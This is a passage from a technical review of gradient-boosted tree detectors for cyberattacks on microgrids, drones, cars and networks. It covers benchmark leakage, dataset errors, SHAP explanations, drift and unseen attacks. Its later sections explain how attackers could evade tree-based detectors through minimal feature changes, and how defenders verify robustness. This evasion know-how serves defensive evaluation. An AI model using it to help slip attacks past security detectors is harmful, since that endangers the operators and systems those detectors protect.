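Studies of attack detection often report higher scores than we would expect from these benchmarks. Ogiesoba-Eguakun and Rath (2026), in *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers*, simulated a small power grid with ten generators, which exchange corrections over a network to keep voltage and frequency steady. They falsified these corrections in six ways, such as adding a constant, adding a slow drift or freezing the value. They simulated one second of normal operation and one second of each attack, and recorded voltage, current, power and frequency every two microseconds.

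The thinned dataset had 1,030,197 rows, with 70% used for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and the same mix of attacks in each part. LightGBM classified rows as normal operation or a specific type of attack with 99.72% accuracy.

This score may reflect an easy test. Rows recorded a few microseconds apart can be almost identical, and a split by rows can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. With only one run of each attack, the test also can't show whether the model would recognise the same attack on another day with a different load. *Beyond IID* reports that splitting a dataset called musk at random, instead of keeping related rows together, brought nearly every model's error close to zero and changed the ranking of the models.

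The study also trained a simpler LightGBM detector that only separates attacks from normal operation. Its accuracy was 94.8%, which is odd because merging the larger model's six attack types into one would do the same job with at least 99.72% accuracy. The difference in the number of trees is a likely explanation. LightGBM adds one tree per class in each round, so the larger model, with seven classes, had 728 trees after 104 rounds. The simpler model stopped at its limit of 200 trees and had its best result in the last round, so it may still have been improving.

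The simpler detector caught more than 99% of attack rows. Since its overall error rate was 5.2%, its false-positive rate must have been higher than 5.2%. That would be a serious problem in a real grid, where nearly all the data is benign.

Ogiesoba-Eguakun and Rath trained only LightGBM models, so their results can't show whether a neural network, or even a linear model, would have done as well. Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, made that comparison for drones. The dataset has about 120,000 records of network traffic, which are either normal or belong to one of four kinds of attack. They removed duplicate rows, kept 20% of the data for testing and tuned 18 models. These are some of the test results:

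| Model | F1 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| RealMLP | 94.3 | 96.4 |
| Random forest | 94.1 | 96.3 |
| LightGBM | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Plain neural network | 90.7 | 94.1 |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 47.1 | 67.9 |

The linear model did too badly for this dataset to be easy in Grinsztajn and colleagues' sense. XGBoost scored highest, but it led RealMLP by only 0.8 percentage points of F1 on a single split. RealMLP beat LightGBM and two other gradient boosting programs, and it led the plain network by more than four times that margin. A study that compares XGBoost only with a plain network would therefore exaggerate the advantage of boosted trees over neural networks.

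### Tuning, scales and missing values

The claim that boosted trees need little tuning holds better for CatBoost than for LightGBM or XGBoost. In *Beyond IID*, tuning raised CatBoost's Elo by 50 points, so the tuned version would beat the default one in about 57% of comparisons. LightGBM gained 158 points, which corresponds to about 71%, and XGBoost gained 112. Someone who runs LightGBM once with its default settings therefore loses a good deal of accuracy. Correcting the predicted probabilities after training also helped the tree models significantly.

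Tuning still takes less time for trees than for neural networks. Trying 25 settings took about 426 seconds per thousand training rows for CatBoost and about 1,317 for RealMLP, even though RealMLP ran on a powerful graphics processor. But foundation models can need less tuning than trees. TabPFN-2.6 reached its rating of 1224 with no tuning, in about 25 seconds per thousand rows.

Boosted trees tolerate features on different scales because each split depends only on the order of a feature's values. Converting pressures from bar to pascals before training changes the threshold in a test such as "pressure change below 0.4 bar" to 40,000, but the same rows go down the same branches. Converting to logarithms also preserves the order, although it can slightly move a threshold that lies halfway between two training values. Most neural networks need features on similar scales, but software can rescale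 them automatically, so trees save work but aren't necessarily more accurate. A trained tree can't adjust if a sensor's units or calibration change later.

*Beyond IID* provides some direct evidence that boosted trees tolerate missing values. They tended to do better against foundation models on datasets with more missing values. The correlation was weak (0.29), and other differences between the datasets may explain part of it. The advantage may also be shrinking, because the foundation model TabPFN-3 marks each missing value and can learn from the marks.

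XGBoost sets its default branches for missing readings according to which training rows had gaps, so they don't guarantee a sensible score. If a sensor dropped out only during harmless maintenance, the model may learn to associate missing readings with normal operation.

Boosted trees are also attractive because their software is mature. In 2022, Grinsztajn and colleagues wrote that most practitioners usually chose tree ensembles such as XGBoost. Erickson and colleagues suspect that people avoid neural networks for tabular data mainly because the code is less well written and maintained. Licences can matter too. The licence for TabPFN-3, a neural network for tabular data, covers research and internal evaluation, and Prior Labs sells separate licences to companies.

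These remarks are about data science in general and offer little evidence about security products. The microgrid study was run only in simulation and the drone study used recorded traffic, so neither shows how boosted trees perform in daily operation.

### Speed and memory

An ordinary processor can run boosted trees quickly because it only has to compare and add numbers. In *Beyond IID*, tuned CatBoost took 0.20 seconds to process a thousand rows on 16 virtual processor cores, while TabPFN-2.6 took 2.39 seconds on an A100, an expensive data-centre graphics processor. But boosted trees are not always faster. Tuned XGBoost took as long as tuned RealMLP, which ran on the graphics processor, and ensembled XGBoost took 6.83 seconds.

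*Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* compared tree ensembles with two early foundation models on a smaller graphics processor. The tree ensembles were at least as accurate on three of four datasets and processed a full test set in 0.40 seconds or less.

The microgrid detectors took 54 to 67 milliseconds per thousand rows, or about 60 microseconds per row, on one core of a cloud server. The study gives 100 to 200 milliseconds as the usual interval between controller updates, which would leave plenty of time to check one row per update. The detectors could not check every row of the simulated data, which arrived about 30 times faster than they could score it.

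Ogiesoba-Eguakun and Rath made their model smaller with knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. The file shrank from 4.83 to 0.60 megabytes and the processing time per thousand rows fell from 67 to about 18 milliseconds, while accuracy went from 99.72% to 99.70%. They argue that the models would fit on microcontrollers and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi, but they took all their measurements on a cloud server. Its processor runs at 2.2 GHz and has 55 megabytes of cache, so a microcontroller would probably be much slower.

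Boosted trees save the most memory when compared with foundation models, which use the training data, or a processed copy of it, every time they predict. For a million training rows, Prior Labs put this copy at about 7 gigabytes for each of the several predictions that TabPFN-3 averages. The larger microgrid model, trained on 721,137 rows, is less than a thousandth the size of one such copy.

Ordinary neural networks can also be small. A network with 36 inputs, two layers of 128 units and seven outputs has about 22,000 weights and takes less than 0.1 megabytes, although it might be less accurate than LightGBM. The two approaches can also be combined, and *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils foundation models into boosted trees that run on an ordinary processor.

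### Explaining an alarm with SHAP

An analyst can read a single small tree by following one path from top to bottom. The larger microgrid model has 728 trees with up to 63 leaves each, or as many as 45,864 leaves, which is too many to follow by eye. When people call boosted trees explainable, they usually mean that software can estimate how much each feature contributed to a score.

The most common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It compares the row under investigation with a reference row, such as a typical benign one. Starting from the reference, it switches the features one at a time to their values in the investigated row and records how the score changes. The change can depend on which features have already switched, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. With n features, the value for feature j is

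φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

Here S ranges over every subset of the features other than j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features have switched. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before j.

The three-tree detector described earlier gives a score of 2.4 to a message rate of 60 and a pressure change of 0.5. The reference is a quiet moment with a rate of 40 and a pressure change of 0.1, which scores −1.7.

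| Order | Change from rate | Change from pressure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate first | −1.7 to +0.2 = 1.9 | +0.2 to +2.4 = 2.2 |
| Pressure first | −0.2 to +2.4 = 2.6 | −1.7 to −0.2 = 1.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 2.25 | 1.85 |

The two values add up to 4.1, the whole difference between the scores, and the message rate appears to matter more. But if the reference rate is 48, which is also benign, instead of 40, the rate gets 1.8 and the pressure change gets 2.2, so the order reverses for the same model and alarm. SHAP software usually averages over many reference rows, which makes the result less arbitrary, but it still depends on which rows someone chose.

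The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so the drone dataset's 22 features would give about 4.2 million sets for each explanation. TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for tree models. The score is a sum over trees, so TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add the results. Within a tree, it tracks all the relevant sets together as it moves down the branches, so its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth. One common version uses the share of training rows that took each branch instead of reference rows.

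SHAP also works with neural networks, and Zarkadis and Douligeris applied it to one as well as to XGBoost. Trees have an advantage mainly because TreeSHAP calculates their SHAP values exactly and quickly.

In the drone study, the most important features for XGBoost were the packet drop rate, the amount and rate of received data, and whether traffic went to port 654. The researchers also used SHAP to examine why XGBoost confused blackhole attacks, in which a node discards traffic it should forward, with wormhole attacks, in which attackers secretly carry traffic between distant parts of the network. Delay, jitter and the number of hops contributed more to some individual predictions than on average, but their values overlapped heavily between the two attacks. An operator could conclude from this that a new measurement would help more than further tuning.

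Correlated features make such explanations harder to trust, because the model can use either feature and the explanation may split the credit between them misleadingly. Zarkadis and Douligeris therefore removed features with correlations of 0.7 or more before using SHAP. Explanations can also become unstable when an attacker alters the input.

The microgrid study shows that feature rankings can mislead. It ranked features by how much the splits on each one improved the training objective, a simpler measure than SHAP. Active power ranked as the dominant predictor and voltage as a moderate one. Yet F1 stayed at 0.9948 when the researchers removed all the active-power readings, while removing the three voltage readings lowered it to 0.9847. The model relied heavily on active power when it was available, but other readings could replace it. An operator who used the ranking to decide which sensors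 to keep might have kept the wrong ones.

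## Unseen attacks, changing data and flawed test sets

A boosted model's score does not show whether an input is unusual, so the detector catches a new attack only if the attack falls in a cell that already raises an alarm. Suppose a network scan sends 80 messages a second while the pressure stays steady. The three-tree detector described earlier scores it +0.2 and raises an alarm, even if the training data had no scans, because the detector learned to associate high message rates with attacks. Forged readings that move the pressure by 0.3 bar at 47 messages a second score −0.9 and pass. The attacker need not have adjusted anything to avoid the alarm, unlike in evasion.

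### Leaving attacks out of training

In 2022, Kus and colleagues tested how well three published detectors catch new attacks, using the gas pipeline recordings, which contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. The detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between classes in feature space) and a recurrent neural network (which reads packets in sequence). In the "all-but-one" experiment, the researchers removed one attack category from the training data and measured how much of that category each detector still caught. In the "only-one" experiment, they trained on benign traffic and a single attack category. They also ran both experiments with individual attack types, averaging over five splits of the data.

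The models missed almost all attacks in some categories when they had not trained on them. The random forest detected 97.8% of malicious parameter commands, such as false set points, when it had trained on that category, but only 2.2% when it had not. For commands that change a device's state, the recurrent network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, hardly changed, so an operator who watched only precision would not have noticed the drop.

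False pressure readings were easier to detect because they came in two related categories, one simple and one complex. The random forest trained without the complex category still caught 55.8% of it. When the researchers trained the model on the simple category alone, it caught 55.0% of the complex one, so nearly all of its success came from the simple category.

The detectors still caught one category they had not trained on, malicious function codes. A function code tells a device which kind of operation to perform. The random forest detected 100% of these packets and the recurrent network 99.9%, but the support vector machine detected only 54.1%. This is probably because the scanning attacks, which were still in the training data, also use function codes that never occur in normal operation. A tree split that separates normal codes from unusual ones can also catch unusual codes that were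 not in the training data.

A similar pattern appeared among three attacks described in the dataset only as random pressure values. Two of them send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught these without specific training. The third mostly sends plausible values, such as 7.52, and all three detectors did much worse on it.

Kus and colleagues did not test a boosted model. The random forest is the most similar model they tested, since it also gives the same score to every input within a cell, and boosted trees may well fail in a similar way. But the recurrent network and the support vector machine had different blind spots on the same data, so we can't assume that boosted trees would share the forest's.

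*MI²DAS* (2026), a framework for industrial networks, uses XGBoost to sort known attacks into types, which doesn't test whether it would detect a new one. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) comes closer to testing this. The researchers added 112,480 synthetic attack samples to normal records from a water-treatment plant, trained classifiers including gradient boosting, and tested them on 36 recorded attacks. Across these tests, the classifiers detected between zero and about 63% of attack rows. The most direct evidence on boosted trees comes from an office-style network, where *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) found that XGBoost detected an average of 40.2% of flows from held-out attack families.

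### When the test resembles the training data

Even for known attacks, a test can be too easy if a random split puts near-identical rows in both the training and test sets, as in the microgrid study. Kampourakis and colleagues found this weakness repeatedly in studies of industrial detectors.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on LightGBM. Their dataset has 3.6 million flows from a testbed of internet-connected devices and includes 126 capture files. They compared a random split with one that kept each capture file entirely in the training set or the test set. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign flows.

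| Features | Detection rate, separate captures (%) | Detection rate, random split (%) | Macro-F1, separate captures (%) | Macro-F1, random split (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All except timestamps | 80.6 | 93.5 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| The same, without device addresses | 79.7 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Traffic behaviour only | 89.3 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

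The random split raised the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points. With only behavioural features, however, it lowered precision from 86.8% with separate captures to 73.4%, which also lowered macro-F1. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers used only three random assignments of captures, and macro-F1 varied a lot between them.

The last row of the table shows a different fault. The testbed's operators recorded benign traffic first and then each type of attack on later days. A tree can pick out the days of a particular attack with two time thresholds, so LightGBM learned the recording schedule. This raised its detection rate for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker redirects local traffic through their own machine, from 35.7% to 99.5%. Keeping captures separate did not prevent this. The shortcut would not help in daily use, because every new timestamp would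 be later than the training data and fall past the trees' last time threshold.

Removing timestamps may not be enough if each kind of attack was recorded separately. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in their own main dataset in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. Their two most important features were the number of packets and the total amount of data in each half-second, which could reflect conditions on the day of recording as easily as the attack. They therefore treat their scores on this dataset as an upper limit.

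### Errors in the benchmark datasets

CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of recordings from a small test network, has more basic faults. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users reported in it and in its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) also mentions mislabelled port scans. Researchers have since repaired or rewritten the program that turns the packets into flows, run it on the original recordings and released corrected versions of the datasets.

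Some errors come from the original recording. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that two attacks in the 2018 dataset contain only packets that open or reset connections. One of these attacks is supposed to be password guessing on a file server, so a detector that scores well on it has learned from connections that contain no password attempts. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes the general danger that a classifier can learn the artefacts of malformed or mislabelled flows instead of the attack.

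Even the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 needs cleaning. Zaro began with 2,099,971 usable flows and removed 384,774, or 18%. All but 28 of those removed were exact duplicates of another flow with the same label, and the other 28 had conflicting labels. If a random split puts 70% of the data in training, a test flow with one duplicate has a 70% chance of having its copy in the training set.

Removing duplicates from control network data, where identical messages are normal, can reduce thousands of routine readings to a single row and so change the false-positive rate. Splitting the recordings by session before removing duplicates would avoid some of this.

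### Changes over time and between sites

Even with clean data, a detector can get worse because the traffic changes. Hoque and colleagues tried to separate this drift from the leakage caused by similar rows appearing in both the training and test sets. They used 1,529 half-second windows of network and electrical data from a power-grid testbed, covering normal operation and five attacks. A random forest reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over all six classes) of 0.96 on a shuffled split. Keeping blocks of time together lowered this to 0.93, and training on the first three-quarters of each recording and testing on the rest lowered it to 0.80.

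They also ran a less erratic test with eight cut-off times, training on everything before each cut-off and testing on the stretch that followed. Gradient boosting averaged 0.89 in this test, compared with 0.95 on a shuffled split, and the forest averaged 0.88. A neural network that also used the four preceding windows fell the most, from 0.99 on the shuffled split to 0.87. The forest tended to do worse at later cut-offs even though it had more training data, which suggests that the data had changed.

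Each recording covers only a few minutes, though. The changes may come from an attack's progress or the experimental conditions, and we can learn little from them about the effects of wear or seasons in a working grid.

On CIC-IDS2017, which covers five days, XGBoost's performance dropped much less. When Zaro trained it on the earliest 70% of the flows in each family and tested it on the rest, it still detected 99.8% of known attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that increase would add about 4,000 false alarms daily.

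The data can change more suddenly when a detector is moved to another site. *can-train-and-test* (2023) provides recordings from four cars, with separate tests for unknown vehicles and unknown attacks. Two cars from the same manufacturer shared only some of their message identifiers, and the payloads were often longer in the newer one. The average F1 across the tested models was 0.50 for known vehicles and known attacks, 0.46 for unknown attacks, and 0.42 for unknown vehicles. These averages are weak evidence because the study did not calculate F1 the same way for every model.

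Gradient boosting had an accuracy of 66% on an unknown vehicle with known attacks. Only about 2.5% of the messages in that test were attacks, so the model must have raised false alarms on at least 31% of all messages. On a known vehicle with unknown attacks, its accuracy was 99.77%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 99.76%, so the result does not show whether the model caught many new attacks. When both the vehicle and the attacks were unknown, accuracy was 99.84%, so an unknown vehicle did not always cause many false alarms.

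### Rare attacks and missing information

A detector can score well overall and still miss every instance of one kind of attack. In Roy and Minu's dataset, 1,611 of more than a million captured flows are DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary requests for internet addresses. With only behavioural features, LightGBM detected none of these flows, yet its macro-F1 was 92.6%. With all the features except timestamps, it detected 27.8%, which the researchers attribute to the model memorising the attacking machine's address.

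Rarity doesn't fully explain why beaconing was hard to detect. The dataset has even fewer flows from password guessing (223) and from false messages in the MQTT device protocol (486), but LightGBM detected about 93% and 89% of them. Each beaconing request looks normal by itself, and only the repetition is suspicious. A table with one row per flow doesn't record that repetition, so giving the rare rows more weight in training would be unlikely to help, but a feature that summarised several flows from the same device might.

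Detectors for industrial traffic have a similar limit. Hoque and colleagues trained one on real traffic that used a power-grid control protocol, using only features from the message headers. It caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that manipulated the values inside messages. The features didn't include those values, so a different model trained on the same features couldn't recover them.

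### A dataset evolved to defeat XGBoost

In *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026) searched for weaknesses in XGBoost by evolving datasets on which it would do badly, instead of testing it on existing data. Their program combined and mutated mathematical formulas, drew 200 points from each one, and trained both XGBoost and a support vector machine to predict the results. It favoured formulas that XGBoost could not learn but the support vector machine could.

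The best formula was surprisingly simple:

y = −0.000135 × cos(x)

XGBoost predicted the same number for every input. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for always predicting the average, was below 0 on all five test portions. The support vector machine, trained on rescaled values, scored at least 0.957.

The cause was a fixed tolerance in XGBoost, which rejects any split with a gain of 0.000001 or less, even when the user sets the penalty for extra leaves to zero. The gain depends on the square of the target values, and these values vary very little. Even a perfect fit to the 160 rows in each training set would reduce the total squared error by only about 0.00000006. XGBoost therefore rejected every split and kept its starting prediction, the average.

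Rescaling y raised the worst R² to 0.993. LightGBM and scikit-learn's random forest did not have the problem. Lopez-Rincon and colleagues reported it to XGBoost's developers, and a correction was in progress in November 2026. Once they rescaled the values, their search found only minimal differences between the two models on formulas of similar complexity.

This failure can occur when a model predicts numbers, and is unlikely to affect an ordinary attack classifier, whose labels are 0 and 1. The best split in the earlier four-row example had a gain of 0.49, nearly half a million times the tolerance. But some detectors predict a sensor reading and raise an alarm when the real value differs. Although boosted trees tolerate features on any scale, XGBoost could fail in this way, without an error message, if the readings it has to predict are tiny numbers in the chosen unit.

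### Remedies and their costs

Retraining is the obvious response to a new attack or a changed process, but it can help with a new attack only after someone has noticed it and labelled examples of it. Adding one new attack to the training data will probably help mainly with that attack and closely related ones. When Kus and colleagues removed a category from training, detection usually changed much less for the other categories than for the one removed. Retraining also changes the detector's scores, so the operator has to set the alarm threshold again and repeat the tests. If an undetected attack is already under way, the new training data may include it as normal behaviour.

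Time-ordered splits need little extra computing, but they improve the estimate of performance rather than the detector. They usually give lower scores, and the score can vary widely with the cut-off date. Across the eight cut-offs in the power-grid test, the random forest's macro-F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. A single cut-off may also leave all the examples of a rare attack on one side. Splitting each attack family separately avoids this, but then the test contains no new families.

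A time-ordered split can also leak information. Kampourakis and colleagues warn about windows that overlap the boundary between training and test data, scaling calculated from the whole dataset, and alarm thresholds chosen with the test data. Roy and Minu recommend putting each capture entirely in either the training set or the test set. This requires several recordings of each attack, which can be expensive when every recording means attacking a physical testbed.

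Another option is to run an anomaly detector, trained only on benign data, alongside the boosted trees. The main drawback is extra false alarms. If each detector raises an alarm on 1% of benign rows, the pair may raise one on up to 2%. Zaro tested two anomaly detectors on CIC-IDS2017 at a 1% false-positive rate. An isolation forest, which looks for rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, caught 10.5% of attack flows on average across attack families. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal rows, caught 4.6%. Both had an AUROC of about 0.9, but they missed most attacks at this false-positive rate because many benign flows look at least as unusual as the attacks.

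Physical measurements may give an anomaly detector more information. Hoque and colleagues simulated a grid with 118 connection points and learned which combinations of voltages and angles occur in normal operation. They then falsified the measurements so that one estimated angle drifted slowly. Their test detected every attack that drifted by at least 0.05 degrees per step and 48% of those that drifted by 0.02 degrees, and it raised a false alarm in one of 90 benign runs. The test needs a model of the grid and a fresh estimate of its state at every step.

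Good results in simulation may not carry over to a real plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one of the severity levels tested, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven simulated disturbances. Detection rates were lower on the real facility, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance.

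## How far an input must move to change the verdict

To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to change an attack's features enough to reach a cell that scores below the alarm threshold. A common measure of robustness at a given input is therefore the smallest change that alters the verdict. The measure also applies to false alarms, but an attack that stops raising an alarm is more worrying.

This distance is measured on the numbers that reach the model and assumes that the attacker can choose them freely. In a physical system the attacker often cannot, so the distance describes a worst case.

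### Four ways to measure a change

When several features change at once, a norm turns the separate changes into a single number. Four norms are common:

- L0 is the number of features that change, however large the changes are.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the size of the largest single change.

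The three-tree detector gives a score of 2.4 to a sample with a message rate of 60 and a pressure change of 0.5. Dividing the rate by 100 puts the two features on similar scales, so the sample becomes (0.60, 0.5) and the rate thresholds become 0.45 and 0.50. The shortest ways to stop the alarm are to lower the rate alone or to lower both features by a smaller amount. The change must be very slightly larger than the distance in the table, because an input exactly on a threshold still counts as above it.

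| Change | New score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate to just below 0.45 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rate to just below 0.50 and pressure change to just below 0.40 | −0.9 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Lowering the rate alone is the smaller change in L0 and L1, while lowering both features is smaller in L2 and L∞. The nearest missed attack therefore depends on the norm. So does the result of a robustness test with a fixed perturbation budget (the largest change the test allows). With a budget of 0.12, the detector fails in L∞ but passes in L1.

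The norm should reflect what an attacker might do. L0 suits an attacker who can forge only a few readings but can set them to any value. L∞ suits small errors in every reading at once, such as sensor noise.

The nearest missed attack also depends on how the features are scaled. In the original units, the L1 distance is about 10.1 for lowering both features and 15 for lowering the rate alone, so the nearest missed attack in L1 is now the one that changes both. Rescaling a feature and its thresholds together does not change the trees' decisions, but it changes every distance except L0. Two robustness figures are therefore comparable only if the features were scaled the same way.

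### What a search can prove

Suppose a tester allows changes of up to 0.12 in each feature of (0.60, 0.5) but alters only one feature at a time. Lowering the rate to 0.48 leaves a score of +0.6, and lowering the pressure change to 0.38 leaves +0.9. The search therefore finds no evasion, although making both changes together would evade the detector with a score of −0.9. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that a failed attack does not show that no evasion exists.

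If a search finds an altered input that evades the detector, the detector is not robust at that distance, and the true minimum distance is the same or smaller. Proving that no evasion exists within a budget requires a verifier, a program that accounts for every input in the budget. When a verifier proves this for an attack sample, the result is called certified detection. Some verifiers can fail to prove true claims, so a failed proof is not evidence that an evasion exists.

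Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show how far apart these results can be. They trained boosted trees with XGBoost on nine datasets, scaled the features to run from 0 to 1, and measured L∞ distances in three ways. An attack that used only the model's decisions gave an upper bound, an exact solver gave the true minimum, and their own verifier gave a lower bound. These are the averages for five of the datasets:

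| Dataset | Smallest change the attack found | Exact minimum | Proven lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Particle collisions | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |

On the web spam data, the average distance the attack moved an input was about 35 times the true minimum, so a tester who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. On the breast cancer data, the same attack came within about 5% of the minimum, so its accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The proven lower bounds were 66% to 100% of the exact values across the nine datasets.

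### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The exact distance is easy to compute for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so a program can measure the distance to every box with the other verdict and take the shortest. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

With many trees, the score depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Twenty trees of depth 5 have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of leaves. Many are impossible because they require contradictory values, such as a rate that is both below 45 and at least 50, but a program still has to identify them.

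Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem could be used to solve all the others quickly.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a member of that family. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

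A 3-SAT puzzle with 13 clauses can be turned into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause becomes a tree. An input scores −13 on a tree if it makes that clause false and +1 otherwise. Summed over the trees, the score is 13 if all the clauses are true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way of finding such inputs would also be a fast way of solving every 3-SAT puzzle. Finding the nearest such input is at least as hard, whatever norm is used to measure distance.

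This is a result about the worst case, and nobody builds detectors out of logic puzzles. Trees from ordinary training may be much easier to analyse. Some simpler models are also easier in principle, as Wang and colleagues worked out for each norm:

| Model | L0 | L1 and L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Many trees with one split each | Fast | NP-complete | Fast |
| Many deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

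With one-split trees, the difficulty comes from dividing a limit on total change among the features. In L∞, each feature has its own limit, so a program can find the worst value of each feature separately. In L0, every changed feature counts equally toward the limit, so the program picks the features that can lower the score most. In L1 and L2, thresholds differ in how much change it takes to cross them and in how much crossing them affects the score. Choosing the best set of crossings within the limit is a form of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

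### Exact distances from an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues calculated exact distances despite this by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can often rule out large groups of possibilities at once. The method needs the complete model, which a defender measuring their own detector has.

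For the three-tree detector, the program would have a yes-or-no variable for each of the four thresholds and another variable for each of the seven leaves. The constraints ensure that the variables describe a possible input. A rate below 0.45 must also be below 0.50, each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and that leaf must match the threshold variables. A final constraint requires the values of the active leaves to add up to less than the alarm threshold.

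The program then minimises the distance. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the L1 cost of lowering the features from (0.60, 0.5) is

0.10 × (rate below 0.50) + 0.05 × (rate below 0.45) + 0.10 × (pressure change below 0.40) + 0.20 × (pressure change below 0.20)

The smallest cost that stops the alarm is 0.15, with a yes for both rate thresholds and a no for both pressure thresholds, which matches the table of distances. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 can have up to 15,000 splits and 16,000 leaves, so its program is much larger, although trees that share a threshold share a variable.

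### Handwritten digits in 2015

The first version of Kantchelian and colleagues' work, from 2015, used this method to compare boosted trees with five other models. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images. The boosted model was an early version of XGBoost with 1,000 trees of depth 4. The other five were two linear models, a support vector machine, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a combination of 60 linear classifiers. The researchers trained the models on 11,876 images. They then took 100 test images that every model had classified correctly and measured the smallest change to each image that altered each model's verdict.

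The boosted trees tied for the lowest error rate but were the least robust in every norm. Changing 8 of the 784 pixels was enough to change the verdict on the median image. The published version added a random forest, which was also among the least robust models.

The comparison is most reliable against the two linear models and the combination of linear classifiers, because the solver found exact minima for all of these and for the trees in L0, L1 and L∞. In L2, it reached its one-hour limit on every image for the trees, so their true distances may be even smaller than reported. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers had only the smallest changes that a search could find. The true minima may also be smaller, so the comparison may exaggerate the trees' disadvantage. The experiment also covered only one trained model of each kind and one pair of digits, and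 neural networks have changed a great deal since.

Later work on the same digits suggests why ordinary boosted trees are so fragile in L∞. More than 80% of the pixels in the wider collection of digit images are completely black or white, with a value of 0 or 1. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) plots the split thresholds of an ordinary boosted model, and many are very close to 0 or 1. A slight change in a pixel's shade can then send the image down the other branch. Avoiding such thresholds does little to improve the ordinary training objective. In the earlier four-row example, a threshold of 45 would have given the same gain as one of 50, despite being much closer to the benign row.

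Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to make the boosted model harder to evade. In each of 60 rounds, they used a fast approximate method to alter up to 10 pixels in every training image to mislead the current model. They then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels and retrained the model. In total they added more than 700,000 images. The first few rounds made the model easier to evade, but the median number of pixels that had to change to evade it eventually rose from 8 to 30. The retrained models also tended to make fewer errors on ordinary test images.

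Retraining increased the distance only in L0, while the distances in L1, L2 and L∞ became significantly smaller than for the original model. The retrained model would be harder to evade by changing a few pixels but easier to evade with faint changes across the image, so calling it "more robust" without naming the norm would be misleading.

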